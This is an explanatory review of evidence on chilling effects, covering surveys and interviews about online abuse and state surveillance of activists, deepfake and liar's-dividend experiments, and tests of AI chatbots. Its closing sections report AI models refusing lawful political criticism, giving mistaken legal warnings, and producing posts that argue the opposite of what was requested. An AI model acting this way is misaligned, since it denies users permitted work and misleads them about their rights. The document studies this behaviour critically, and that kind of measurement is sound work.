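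Seven in ten of the 641 respondents had faced online violence linked to their work, according to Down To Earth's *Seven in ten women rights defenders and journalists face online abuse*. The respondents averaged only about five per country. No register of the world's women activists and journalists exists from which to draw a random sample, so the percentages describe only the women who answered. Women who have suffered abuse have more reason to take part, which would make abuse look more common than it is.

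Selection can also make surveys understate the harm, because women who have left public life are difficult to find. Suppose 45 of 100 journalists censor themselves, and ten of the 45 then give up journalism. A survey of the remaining 90 would find 35 who censor themselves, or 39 per cent, so the measured rate would fall even though the harm had grown. To count withdrawal, researchers would need to start with a list of women in public roles and later find out what became of them, including those who no longer answer.

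The survey does at least limit how much of the self-censorship could have come from deepfake victims. About 263 of the women censored themselves on social media and about 38 had been victims of deepfakes, so even if all the victims censored themselves, they would make up only about 15 per cent of the self-censoring group. The larger group who reported AI-assisted abuse of any kind could make up anywhere from none to nearly 60 per cent of it.

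Deepfakes may also frighten women who have never been victims. A woman who has seen a colleague targeted may stop posting photographs of herself. Others have faced older forms of abuse. UN Women reports that 12 per cent had seen personal images of themselves shared without their consent, and nearly a third had received unsolicited sexual advances in digital messages. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would have to compare women who had faced AI-assisted abuse with women who had faced similarly severe abuse without it, and ask women who had faced neither what they were afraid of.

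Where women censor themselves matters as much as how many do. *Abuse of women journalists made 'easier and more damaging' by AI* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that 45 per cent of the journalists censored themselves on social media, but only about 22 per cent did so in their work. A reporter who stops arguing with strangers online but still publishes her investigation says less publicly and may lose some readers. If she drops the investigation, the public loses a story it may never hear about, so self-censorship at work is probably more harmful, even though it is less common.

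### Interviews in Zimbabwe and Uganda

Interviewers can ask what happened next. Murray and colleagues interviewed 32 people in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe, choosing opposition politicians, journalists and activists who had experienced government surveillance or strongly suspected it. Stevens and colleagues wrote a separate study of the Zimbabwean interviews, one of which was with a state security agent. Both papers use some of the same quotations, so they should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

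The interviewees described three main effects: they censored themselves, people avoided anyone the state seemed to be watching, and groups lost the trust they needed to organise. Their examples are much more specific than a rating on a five-point scale. A television station's owners asked a Ugandan who used to speak plainly on air to tone it down, and he said, "now I have to talk in parables". Zimbabwean artists turned down well-paid work that might have brought them into conflict with the authorities.

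One prominent Zimbabwean said that about a third of their tweets came from other people, including some in government, who were afraid to raise a subject themselves. Counting tweets on these subjects would miss some of the fear, since the opinions still appeared, and a survey of the frightened contributors would not show that their information had reached the public.

Lost trust had the clearest consequences for protest. Stevens and colleagues interviewed an activist whose partner used a false name and never let her see his identity papers. He once called to ask whether she was going to a demonstration. She lied that she was busy at home, then went and saw him there. Afterwards she felt constantly watched and would leave friends at a bar without saying goodbye. She also described holding small demonstrations with trusted friends instead of large ones. Keeping demonstrations small protects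 the organisers, but a movement that admits only people its members already trust will struggle to hold large protests.

The Zimbabwean authorities also openly used surveillance to frighten people. When one activist went to a police station to give notice of a meeting, officers questioned her about her social media posts. In 2007 the state secretly filmed the Catholic archbishop and government critic Pius Ncube in his bedroom, and the footage appeared on prime-time television. He resigned and stopped commenting on politics. A security minister later warned other critics that the state could visit their bedrooms too. Officials who make such threats expect a chilling effect, which is some evidence that one exists, although they may overrate their methods.

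Murray and colleagues argue that a pattern across many accounts answers Solove's objection to relying on people's own accounts, and it partly does. Forty-four people in two countries are unlikely to have invented the same details, and several of their claims, such as that demonstrations became smaller, can be checked. But the researchers chose people who had been watched or believed they had, and did not interview similar activists who felt unwatched. The common themes therefore cannot show how much activists would have changed their behaviour even if they had not felt watched.

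Violence is the obvious alternative explanation. Zimbabwe's government has detained, tortured and abducted opponents, and several interviewees said they feared this. Surveillance added to the threat by making them easier to find. Murray and colleagues consider it untenable to separate the effect of one surveillance technique from the rest, and they may be right about these cases.

The interviews are weak evidence about AI in particular, because the mistrust that the activists described began with human informers. Stevens and colleagues found that informers were often cheaper in Zimbabwe than technical surveillance. Informers joined WhatsApp groups that members thought were private and took screenshots that led to arrests, which encryption can't prevent. AI might let the authorities read far more of what such informers collect.

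### The UN study of activists in 84 countries and territories

Daragh Murray and Pete Fussey, who worked on both African papers, joined the UN special rapporteur Gina Romero for a much wider study, *Pushed Into the Shadows* (April 2026). It supplied the evidence for the UN report mentioned earlier on surveillance and the rights to assembly and association. Computer Weekly reports in *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds* that they gathered testimony from 152 activists, human rights defenders and journalists who had been targeted with digital surveillance. The consultations also included public defenders, according to Ghosh's *On the State's Radar* (2026).

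The testimonies average fewer than two for each of the 84 countries and territories, which leaves almost no basis for comparing countries.

The most original findings are about organisations. Romero (2026), in *The Quiet Erosion of Collective Action Under Digital Surveillance*, describes several ways in which surveillance can weaken a group without anyone banning it:

- **Lost trust:** colleagues, allies and even relatives keep away from people who may be under surveillance, for fear of guilt by association.
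- **Deleted archives:** groups take down websites and records to protect their staff and contacts, and lose the knowledge stored there.
- **Lost donors:** some donors are afraid of the association. Others lose sight of groups that have gone quiet on social media.
- **Diverted money:** groups spend on digital security what they would have spent on their work.
- **Departures:** some people burn out and leave human rights work entirely.

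These losses can reinforce each other. For example, a small legal-aid group might learn that there is spyware on its director's phone, delete its case archive and stop posting. A foundation that used to read those posts might then fund another group, leaving the legal-aid group to pay for new phones out of a smaller budget. The group could end up helping half as many people even if no single member censored herself very much. InDepthNews mentions organisations that pay salaries in cryptocurrency or send staff on long journeys for sensitive meetings, which small and rural groups are least able to afford.

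Groups that continue their work may change how they describe it. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *UN Special Rapporteur Report* describes groups removing critical words from campaign materials and reports to donors, and relabelling human rights work as neutral "aid". This is organisational conformity. The new labels may disguise unchanged work, or the work itself may have become tamer, and only someone who knew what the staff did day to day could tell which.

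Some of these losses may have other causes. Romero herself notes that civil society is in a funding crisis, so a group may lose a donor who has run out of money. Laws can also frighten people without any surveillance. Lawyers' Rights Watch Canada notes in its *Oral Statement to the 62nd Session of the UN Human Rights Council* (2026) that people in Russia who repost messages from certain banned organisations risk up to six years in prison. Surveillance makes the authorities more likely to notice a repost, but many Russians would hesitate over a six-year sentence even if they thought detection unlikely.

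In research by The Citizen Lab (2026), a University of Toronto group that investigates digital threats, human rights defenders in exile still felt that the authorities of their home countries were constantly monitoring them. Often, merely presuming that those authorities were collecting data was enough to chill them. These cases come closer to isolating the fear of being watched, although many exiles also have relatives at home whom the government could punish.

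*Digital surveillance is breaking activist mental health* (Romero, 2026) makes the stronger claim that state surveillance has directly caused depression and post-traumatic stress disorder among activists. Testimony can establish that activists are suffering and that they blame surveillance, but it cannot separate the effects of surveillance from those of the arrests, threats and years of exhausting work that many of them have also endured.

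*Pushed Into the Shadows* thus documents mechanisms, but not how common they are. The sample consists of people who had been targeted, so even if all 152 had described lost trust, the share of all activists who have lost trust could still be small or large. Sample size is a secondary problem, because a thousand more testimonies chosen in the same way would not remove this selection bias. To estimate prevalence, researchers would need to know how many activists there are, and to hear from those who were never targeted or who were targeted but little affected.

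Researchers could count some of the effects of these mechanisms. A deleted website leaves a trace in public web archives, unlike a post that nobody wrote, and published financial accounts may show when a group lost donors or began to spend more on security. Researchers could list organisations before a government's purchase of spyware became public, then check a few years later how many had closed, gone quiet or changed the description of their work. They could use a similar list from a country where no such story broke to estimate how many would have done so anyway.

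## Studies of lowered trust

The activists in Zimbabwe and Uganda stopped trusting people. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, they may also stop trusting recordings, photographs and news reports, including genuine ones. This loss of trust can affect audiences whom nobody has threatened, whereas deepfake abuse can frighten women out of public life.

This doubt is useful to anyone with something to hide. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Robert Chesney described a "liar's dividend", in which a guilty person dismisses real evidence as fake and hopes that the public, knowing how easy faking has become, will give them the benefit of the doubt. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) gives several examples. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister responded to images of police violence in Catalonia by saying that he had seen "fake photos". In Gabon, an allegation that a video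 of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped to spur a failed coup. The Spanish minister's excuse did not depend on AI, which is a reason to be careful about how much of the dividend to blame on it.

### Belief and discernment

Doubt is harmful only if people doubt things that are true. Researchers therefore measure discernment, which is how much more often people believe true items than false ones. Suppose people believe 70 per cent of true news items and 40 per cent of false ones, and these figures fall to 60 and 30 per cent after they see a warning about deepfakes. Discernment is 30 percentage points both before and after, so the warning has made people more suspicious without making them better at spotting fakes. They now reject some true items that they would have believed.

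A survey that asked how much people trusted what they saw would record a fall, but the same fall could come from very different changes:

| | Believe true items | Believe false items | Average belief | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 70% | 40% | 55% | 30 points |
| People doubt everything more | 60% | 30% | 45% | 30 points |
| People doubt only fakes more | 70% | 20% | 45% | 50 points |
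| People doubt only true items more | 50% | 40% | 45% | 10 points |

If half the items are true, average belief falls by 10 points in all three cases. The warning worked exactly as intended in one case and only did harm in another, so a single trust score is not enough to tell them apart.

Psychologists often use a version of this calculation from signal detection theory, which deals with how people pick out a signal from noise. If *H* is the share of true items a person believes and *F* the share of false ones, then

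*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the ability to tell true from false, and *c* is the general leaning, with positive values for people who tend to disbelieve. In the example, *d′* stays at 0.78 while *c* moves from −0.14 to +0.14. (The two measures of discernment do not always agree so neatly, because a 10-point drop from 95 per cent is a bigger move on the bell curve than a 10-point drop from 70.)

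### Obama's insult

In 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick published an early experiment on deepfakes and trust. They used a BuzzFeed video in which a synthetic Barack Obama calls Donald Trump a crude name, and the comedian Jordan Peele then reveals that he is supplying the voice. A sample of 2,005 people, chosen to resemble the British population, watched either the full video or one of two shorter clips without the reveal. All then answered whether Obama had ever called Trump that name.

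Leaving out the reveal did not deceive more people; between 15 and 17 per cent said yes in every group. But 35 to 37 per cent of those who saw the clips said they didn't know, compared with 27.5 per cent of those who saw the full video. People who were unsure also reported less trust in news on social media, by 0.175 points on a four-point scale, after adjustment for their earlier trust in it.

The implied effect on trust is tiny, although later papers cite this as evidence that deepfakes erode trust in news. The clips raised uncertainty by 8.5 percentage points, so the implied loss of trust is 0.085 × 0.175, or about 0.015 points. That figure assumes that uncertainty caused the lower trust. Vaccari and Chadwick randomly assigned the videos but not the uncertainty, and people who say "I don't know" may differ from others in ways that the adjustment missed. Nobody in the study watched an ordinary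 video, so the difference in uncertainty may have arisen because the clips made people less certain or because the reveal made them more certain.

### Politicians who call real evidence fake

Schiff and colleagues tested the liar's dividend directly, in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read a report or watched a video of a real episode in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, they then saw either no response from the politician or an invented one, which falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. One version of the claim stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days, and the other blamed political opponents. At the end, the researchers told participants that the politicians had not made these claims.

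After a written report, the claims raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations when they stressed uncertainty and by 0.21 when they blamed opponents. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent, a large drop for one short statement. Even supporters of the other party became less opposed to the politician.

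The same tactic mostly failed after a video. Stressing uncertainty never produced a significant gain. Blaming opponents didn't either in 2021, but it raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022. By then only 8 per cent of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22 per cent in the first experiment. Greater awareness may explain the change, though the later experiment also took place just after an election, when partisan feeling was high. The comparison between text and video is imperfect because the politicians told a bolder lie about the videos, claiming that somebody had manufactured them, than about the written stories, which they only said were untrue.

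So the dividend was most reliable for written reports, which people could fake long before AI. A further experiment by Schiff and colleagues is another reason to be cautious about blaming AI. It compared a claim of misinformation with an apology and with a plain denial. The claim beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but it beat the plain denial by only 0.06, which could easily have been chance. Politicians have always denied things, so AI's effect should be measured against a liar who says "I never said that", rather than one who says nothing. Plain denials may work better than they used to because people have grown used to fakes, but this experiment could not test that.

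Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, doubted that video was so safe. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of an American state politician whose speech was slurred, along with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either a claim that the clip was a deepfake or an apology. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership between 1.1 and 1.4 points higher on a seven-point scale, and were more inclined to think the video was manipulated.

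That is a big difference, but much of it may come from the harm done by apologising, which confirms the allegation. The experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent. The study's analysis supports this reading, since only 0.20 of the total difference of 1.22 points came through the belief that the video was fake. The participants also didn't know the politicians, whereas some of the clips that Schiff and colleagues used were already familiar. The experiment shows that a deepfake claim can make people doubt a genuine video, but it is weaker evidence that lying helps a politician more than staying silent.

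Outside the laboratory, *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) compares how people in Sudan reacted to a real deepfake and to a recording that was only alleged to be one. They trusted the alleged fake less, and were less certain about it, than the actual fake. The liar's dividend predicts this result, but two cases involving different people can't establish the cause. Some members of the public weren't persuaded by the claim that the recording was fake, and one told the man in it that he was too unimportant for anyone to fake his voice.

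Schiff and colleagues expected false claims to reduce trust in the media generally, but trust was no lower after a false claim than after silence. It was 0.12 standard deviations lower than after an apology, but an apology confirms that the journalists were right, so it may have raised trust. Grohmann and colleagues found no significant change in trust in the media. A single lie seems to affect what people think of one story and one politician. Repeated lies might also reduce trust in the media, but experiments lasting a few minutes are badly suited to testing this.

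### Labels, warnings and tips

Labels could help people tell what is fake, and the European Union's AI Act requires some AI-generated content to carry a disclosure. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested such labels on 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Each participant saw 24 social media posts, each with a picture and a claim, adapted from real posts on fact-checking sites. Half the pictures were AI-generated, and half the claims in each set were true. One group saw no labels, one saw a label on every AI picture, and one saw labels that were wrong a third of the time.

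Because true and false claims appeared with both kinds of picture, the researchers could see whether labels made people more accurate or just more suspicious of AI pictures. The labels had these effects:

- **False claims with AI pictures:** people rejected slightly more of them, 84.9 per cent with a label against 82.1 per cent without.
- **True claims with AI pictures:** people believed fewer of them.
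- **False claims with human-made pictures:** people believed more of them, apparently because the missing label reassured them.
- **True claims with human-made pictures:** there was no detectable change.

Sensitivity fell from 0.47 without labels to 0.41 with them. The drop is small and only just statistically significant, but labels certainly did not improve sensitivity. They moved trust from labelled posts to unlabelled ones, whether or not the claims were true, but did not change people's general leaning towards disbelief.

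Participants were suspicious to begin with; their average leaning, 0.47, corresponds very roughly to believing 40 per cent of the true posts and 25 per cent of the false ones. The researchers had told them that the task was to identify false claims, which probably made them warier than they would be while scrolling on a phone. The design may also understate how useful labels are, because half of the AI pictures illustrated true claims. If most AI pictures in real news feeds accompany false claims, it is sensible to treat the label as a warning, though less so as honest publishers start using AI illustrations.

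Labels have less effect on arguments than on pictures. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Messages about public policy moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the writer, and most participants believed the label. The difference makes sense because an argument's quality, unlike a photograph's value as evidence, doesn't depend on how it was made.

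General warnings have a worse record. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which warnings made people equally more sceptical of real and fake videos, because people could not tell which were which (the "doubt everything" row of the table). But *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) found that short tips about specific visual flaws helped people recognise fake images without making them doubt authentic ones, probably because the tips told them where to look. Such tips will stop working as image generators stop making those mistakes, and a viewer who relies on an outdated tip may trust a fake image because, for example, its hands have the right number of fingers.

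### A newspaper quiz in Germany

People who trust the news less may read less of it, which would be a form of withdrawal. They may also choose their news more carefully. Campante, Durante and colleagues studied this with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a large German newspaper, in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2026). In February and March 2025, 17,199 of its readers took one of two quizzes. In one, readers had to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones, and got only 28 per cent of the answers right. In the other, they had to say where real pictures had been taken, and got 88 per cent right.

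The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It also lowered trust in every outlet the researchers asked about, from TikTok to the Süddeutsche Zeitung, by about 0.05 standard deviations overall. (Campante and colleagues give the fall as 0.1 in the abstract of their working paper.) Yet over the next three days, readers who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's pages 2.5 per cent more often than those who had taken the other quiz. Five months later, about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions.

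Campante and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Fakes make every source less reliable, but a newspaper that checks its pictures loses less reliability than a social media feed. Readers can therefore trust the newspaper a little less than before but need it more. A researcher would have reported harm from the trust scores alone but a benefit from the visits alone.

The result may not extend far beyond this newspaper. About 94 per cent of participants were subscribers, and average trust in the Süddeutsche Zeitung was 2.9 out of 3. The increase came from readers who visited the site often, while light readers hardly changed. Someone with no trusted newspaper to turn to might respond to the same quiz by giving up on the news. The newspaper also ran the quiz, so readers may have rewarded it for taking the problem seriously. A follow-up survey of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no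 remaining effect on concern.

### Chatbots that canvass for votes

Political campaigns can now use chatbots to talk to voters without deceiving them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) examined how people react to this. The researchers recruited 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain, and asked each to name a political issue that mattered to them. Participants then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to talk with them. The researchers randomly varied whether participants would talk to a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether the campaign aimed to inform or persuade them.

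The following differences between AI and human outreach are in points on a seven-point scale:

| Outcome | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Intention to avoid future campaigns | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 |
| Feeling that the outreach threatened their freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 |
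| Acceptability of the outreach | −0.58 | −0.55 |

People thought worse of an organisation that used a chatbot, but were just as willing to talk to it. The study was large enough for its margins of error to rule out a fall in willingness of much more than 0.2 points. Trust in an organisation and participation in its activities can evidently change separately, so a study has to measure both to show what happened to each.

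The intention to avoid future campaigns suggests that participation might still fall later. AI raised this intention by nearly as much as an open attempt to persuade did (0.42 points in the United States and 0.56 in Britain). If people acted on it, campaigns that used chatbots would make voters harder to reach for every other campaign, including those that sent humans. But the participants only read a description for about 20 seconds and never talked to a chatbot, so they may forget the intention by the next election. Avoiding campaigns is also a mild kind of withdrawal, because a voter who ignores campaigners can still vote, argue with friends and join a march.

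The average may also hide opposite reactions. In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations responded more favourably to a chatbot relative to a human than other people did. Similarly, patients disclosed more to a virtual interviewer when they thought no human was in control. In the United States, people who considered AI risky were less willing to engage with a chatbot than those who did not. Using AI may therefore bring some shy people into politics and put off some worried ones, leaving the total unchanged.

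The threat here also differs from the one in the surveillance experiments, because nobody told participants that the chatbot would record their opinions or pass them on. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think that people object because canvassing is a job for someone who can hold convictions and answer for them. If they are right, the lower ratings reflect disapproval more than fear, and calling them a chilling effect would use the term too broadly.

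### The sceptical case

Sceptics point out that trust in the news was falling well before generative AI. Vaccari and Chadwick described a worldwide decline in early 2020. Trust also varied across the experiments by Schiff and colleagues. Among participants who saw no false claim, 28 per cent said they trusted the media in February 2021, 33 per cent a few months later and 23 per cent in November 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. These were separate samples and the researchers did not design them to track a trend, so some of the movement may be noise. But researchers who began a repeated survey in 2023 and found a similar fall could easily blame it on AI.

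This objection is strong against anyone who treats a falling trend as proof that AI has lowered trust, but AI could still have steepened a decline that was already under way. To detect that, researchers would have to compare the slope before and after a chosen date, as Penney did with Wikipedia readers. They would struggle to choose the date, since fakes became convincing gradually, and to find a comparison country where people had not heard about them. Surveys of confidence in elections are also hard to interpret because supporters of the losing side tend to lose confidence whether or not anybody has faked anything.

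Sceptics also argue that alarm about fakes may do more damage than the fakes themselves. Evidence on exposure supports them. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that most deepfakes reached small audiences and came from accounts with few followers. Highly realistic ones were rare but drew more engagement than most kinds of political deepfake. But many people were worried about fakes even before the tools to make them were widespread. In a 2019 survey that Schiff and colleagues cite, 90 per cent of Americans said altered videos and images caused confusion.

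When fakes are rare, general suspicion makes people reject many more true items than false ones. Suppose 950 of every 1,000 news items people see are true, and a warning makes people 10 percentage points less likely to believe any given item, true or false. They will reject 95 more true items and 5 more false ones. That could still be worthwhile if the false items were investment scams, but not if they were silly pictures of politicians.

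The evidence on alarm is more mixed. General warnings have made people doubt genuine videos, but the German quiz, which was designed to be alarming, lowered trust only slightly, and its effect on concern did not last. Vaccari and Chadwick's full video, which explained the trick, left people less uncertain than the deceptive clips did. These experiments did not compare alarm and fakes in the same population, so it is still unclear which does more damage. They suggest that teaching people how to check a picture is safer than telling them they can no longer trust what they see.

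## Tests of AI models

The studies described so far all observed people or asked them questions. Researchers who test AI models usually send a model a set of written requests, called prompts, instead and record what it produces. The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of requests that the model declines. If it declines 30 of 200 requests for satirical poems, its refusal rate is 15 per cent.

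Tests of AI models cost little to run, and other researchers can repeat them. They show which lawful requests a model refuses, and whether it refuses requests on some subjects more often than on others. But they don't involve users, so they can't show what users stop asking.

### The Oversight Board's test of political criticism

The Oversight Board is a group of experts who rule on disputed content decisions at Meta, which funds the group through an independent trust. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes a March 2026 test of ten large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, from six companies. The researchers asked about ten jurisdictions. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US have no such laws or hardly enforce them. In each place the researchers chose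 four targets: a named leader, a high office such as "the King", a governing institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole.

The researchers used seven prompts for each target. In two, they asked for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. In three, they asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target had done a good job, whether the user should support it, and whether there were good reasons to protest against it. In the last two, they asked for an argument justifying violence against the target and a limerick depicting or endorsing it. Because a model can respond differently to the same prompt, they sent each one five times. Of 14,000 requests, 13,524 produced a usable response. Software classified each response as refusal or compliance, and its classifications matched those of human reviewers on 97 per cent of a sample of 390. An evasive response,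 such as a limerick with no criticism in it, counted as a refusal.

The models refused 34 per cent of requests for critical material about the restrictive jurisdictions and 14 per cent of those about the permissive ones, so refusals were more than twice as likely. The other prompts showed no such gap. Models refused 41 per cent of requests for an opinion in both groups, and more than nine in ten requests involving violence. For critical material, the results varied widely between models:

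| Model (developer) | Refusals, permissive group | Refusals, restrictive group |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

Going by the overall averages, the remaining two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, together refused more than 40 per cent of the permissive requests and about two-thirds of the restrictive ones.

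For a given model and target, the odds of a refusal were about 8.6 times higher in the restrictive group. The averages of 34 and 14 per cent suggest an odds ratio of only about 3.2. The two figures differ because some models refuse far more often than others to begin with, just as people's starting points varied widely in the Swiss experiment. The margin of error on the 8.6 is wide, from 2.75 to 27, because the thousands of responses concern only ten jurisdictions. Testing 50 countries would narrow it, whereas sending each prompt 50 times instead of five would hardly help.

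### Why the models refused

The Board says it can't determine the cause. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Board member Suzor suggests that careless development could explain many of the results without deliberate censorship. The table gives this some support, because Google's two models behaved quite differently, which would be odd if the company had decided to protect foreign governments from criticism.

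The results for Taiwan don't fit the idea that models reflect local law. Taiwan protects free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions, above one of the restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 per cent of requests for material critical of Taiwanese targets, against 7.5 per cent for the other four permissive jurisdictions. Some labels in the Board's figures for Taiwan seem to be mixed up, since those for the Gemini models match the DeepSeek rates given elsewhere, but the Claude Sonnet 4 figures fit its overall rate. Perhaps the models treat anything connected with the dispute over Taiwan as sensitive.

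Training data could also carry one government's preferences into a model built elsewhere. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* mentions a separate study in which scholars at American universities questioned chatbots in several languages. They found that models built in the United States were vulnerable to foreign controls if they were trained on non-English text that governments had influenced. The Board used only English, so it could have missed larger differences in Thai or Turkish.

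The models' own explanations do not help settle this. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write a flyer against Turkey's president and cited a rule about all political figures, "regardless of country", yet it wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles in all five attempts. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to the monarchy, although the request came from an Australian internet address. A mistaken explanation may still affect the person who reads it. If Schauer is right that people hold back when they overestimate their legal risk, a user in Australia who is wrongly told by a chatbot that her flyer breaks the law may abandon it and hold back other political speech as well.

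The Board worries about people in Brisbane who can't get help making flyers for demonstrations against events in China. But its flyer prompt placed the protest inside the jurisdiction being criticized, where the user could be imprisoned for a flyer. A refusal that cites the danger is easier to defend there than in Brisbane, though many activists would rather judge the risk themselves. The limerick prompt is a fairer test of the Brisbane case because it mentioned no protest. Most models refused it less often than the flyer prompt.

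Some of the answers that counted as compliance may discourage people more than the refusals did. Answers that gave an opinion were more likely to say there was no good reason to protest when the government was restrictive. Of the 232 answers that said this about restrictive governments, 57 per cent mentioned risk, either in the answer or in the model's reasoning, compared with 12 per cent of the 145 about permissive ones. Someone in Bangkok who is refused help with a protest flyer can write it herself, but a warning may dissuade her from marching, though it may also be good advice.

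Unlike in ordinary use, the researchers switched off the cloud providers' extra safety filters and told each model to follow the user's instructions exactly. Both changes probably lowered the refusal rates. Developers update their models every few months, so the table shows only how the models behaved in March 2026.

### Refusal rates depend on the request

The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, ran a broader test in August and September 2025. It sent eight models 64 prompts each on lawful but controversial subjects, such as transgender athletes and reparations for slavery. Grok 4 refused none, Gemini 2.5 Flash 9 per cent, GPT-5 20 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 27 per cent. Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused the most, at 47 per cent. Refusals had fallen since a smaller test in February 2024, when Google's model refused 54 per cent and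 Anthropic's 64 per cent.

Whether Claude Sonnet 4 complied depended heavily on the form of the request. It fulfilled all 24 requests to set out the arguments for a position, so its users could learn about every view in the test, but it fulfilled only 58 per cent of the 40 requests for a Facebook post promoting one.

Refusal rates were far lower when the task was to repeat Wikipedia articles. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that runs the same test every two weeks. It covers 421 social issues, mostly taken from the Pew Research Center's research topics, with 20 more that Chinese censors often target. The system sends a model each of 3,121 Wikipedia articles on these issues after the words "repeat after me", and records whether the model refuses. In summer 2025, refusal rates ranged from 1.2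 per cent for GPT-5 to 3.9 per cent for GPT-4.1.

GPT-5 refused 1.2 per cent of requests in one test and 20 per cent in another at about the same time. Both figures are accurate, but neither measures how often GPT-5 refuses ordinary users, who send a different mix of requests. An average can also hide a high refusal rate on particular subjects. DeepSeek's overall refusal rate in English was only 2.5 per cent, but it refused about 31 per cent of the articles on subjects that are sensitive in China.

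Even the fall from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 is less impressive than it looks. Almost 70 per cent of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the article. Without those, its rate would have been about 1.2 per cent too. (Length may not have been the real reason. GPT-4.1 called an article on the persecution of Uyghurs too long, but repeated longer articles on more than 380 occasions.)

AI Watchman's main advantage is that it can detect changes that a company has not announced. In August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles about Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 per cent within two weeks. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for articles on abortion rose from zero to 20 per cent, in the same week that Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion pills. Dai and colleagues can only speculate about a connection, and the second rise came from two articles. They later sent GPT-4.1 an article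 on anti-abortion movements another 100 times, and it refused 75 times, although it had never refused that article in the regular tests. A single run can therefore give the wrong impression of how a model treats an article, and a small change between two runs may be chance.

A model that rarely refuses requests may still fail to carry them out. In a companion test for The Future of Free Speech, Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro turned 50 news headlines into 264 questions and asked four models to argue both sides. None of the models refused, but when the researchers asked for social media posts arguing "no" to a question, GPT-4o and DeepSeek's model argued "yes" 22 per cent of the time. For example, a request for a post against public funding of broadcasting produced a post in favour of it.

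The software that judged which side a post took was right only 89 per cent of the time. Its errors can't explain most of the 22 per cent, because it found the wrong stance in only about 3 per cent of the posts from Google's and xAI's models. Some of the reversals may have been simple mistakes, since the instructions were rather complicated. A refusal rate of zero would not have revealed any of the reversals.

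### A refusal is not a chilling effect

Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, a commentary on the Board's results, highlights a refusal rate of 45 per cent for China and asks whether the models "self-censor". The term is misleading because a model that declines to write a flyer is not holding back an opinion for fear of the consequences. Its refusal restricts the user, and any chilling effect comes later, if she stops making such requests or if other people never make them because they have heard about refusals, account bans or companies reading chats.

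A chatbot's refusal rate and its chilling effect can move in opposite directions. Suppose a chatbot gets 10,000 requests a week, of which 1,000 are about abortion. It refuses half of those and nothing else, so its refusal rate in real use is 5 per cent. Half the people who used to ask about abortion then stop asking. The chatbot now refuses 250 of 9,500 requests, or 2.6 per cent. The company's records would show an improvement, although users are asking 500 fewer questions a week. A test with fixed prompts would show no change. A model that never refuses anything could still have a large chilling effect if its users believed the police could read their conversations.

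Some researchers have studied how people react to refusals, mostly by asking what they think of them. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each judged 18 responses. They liked correct answers best, then invented ones, and refusals least, even though they recognised that the invented answers were less accurate. Explaining a refusal made people more satisfied when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. In another user study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), people reacted most negatively to flat refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt refusal can feel like rejection to someone in distress who has turned to a chatbot, and that this can damage trust.

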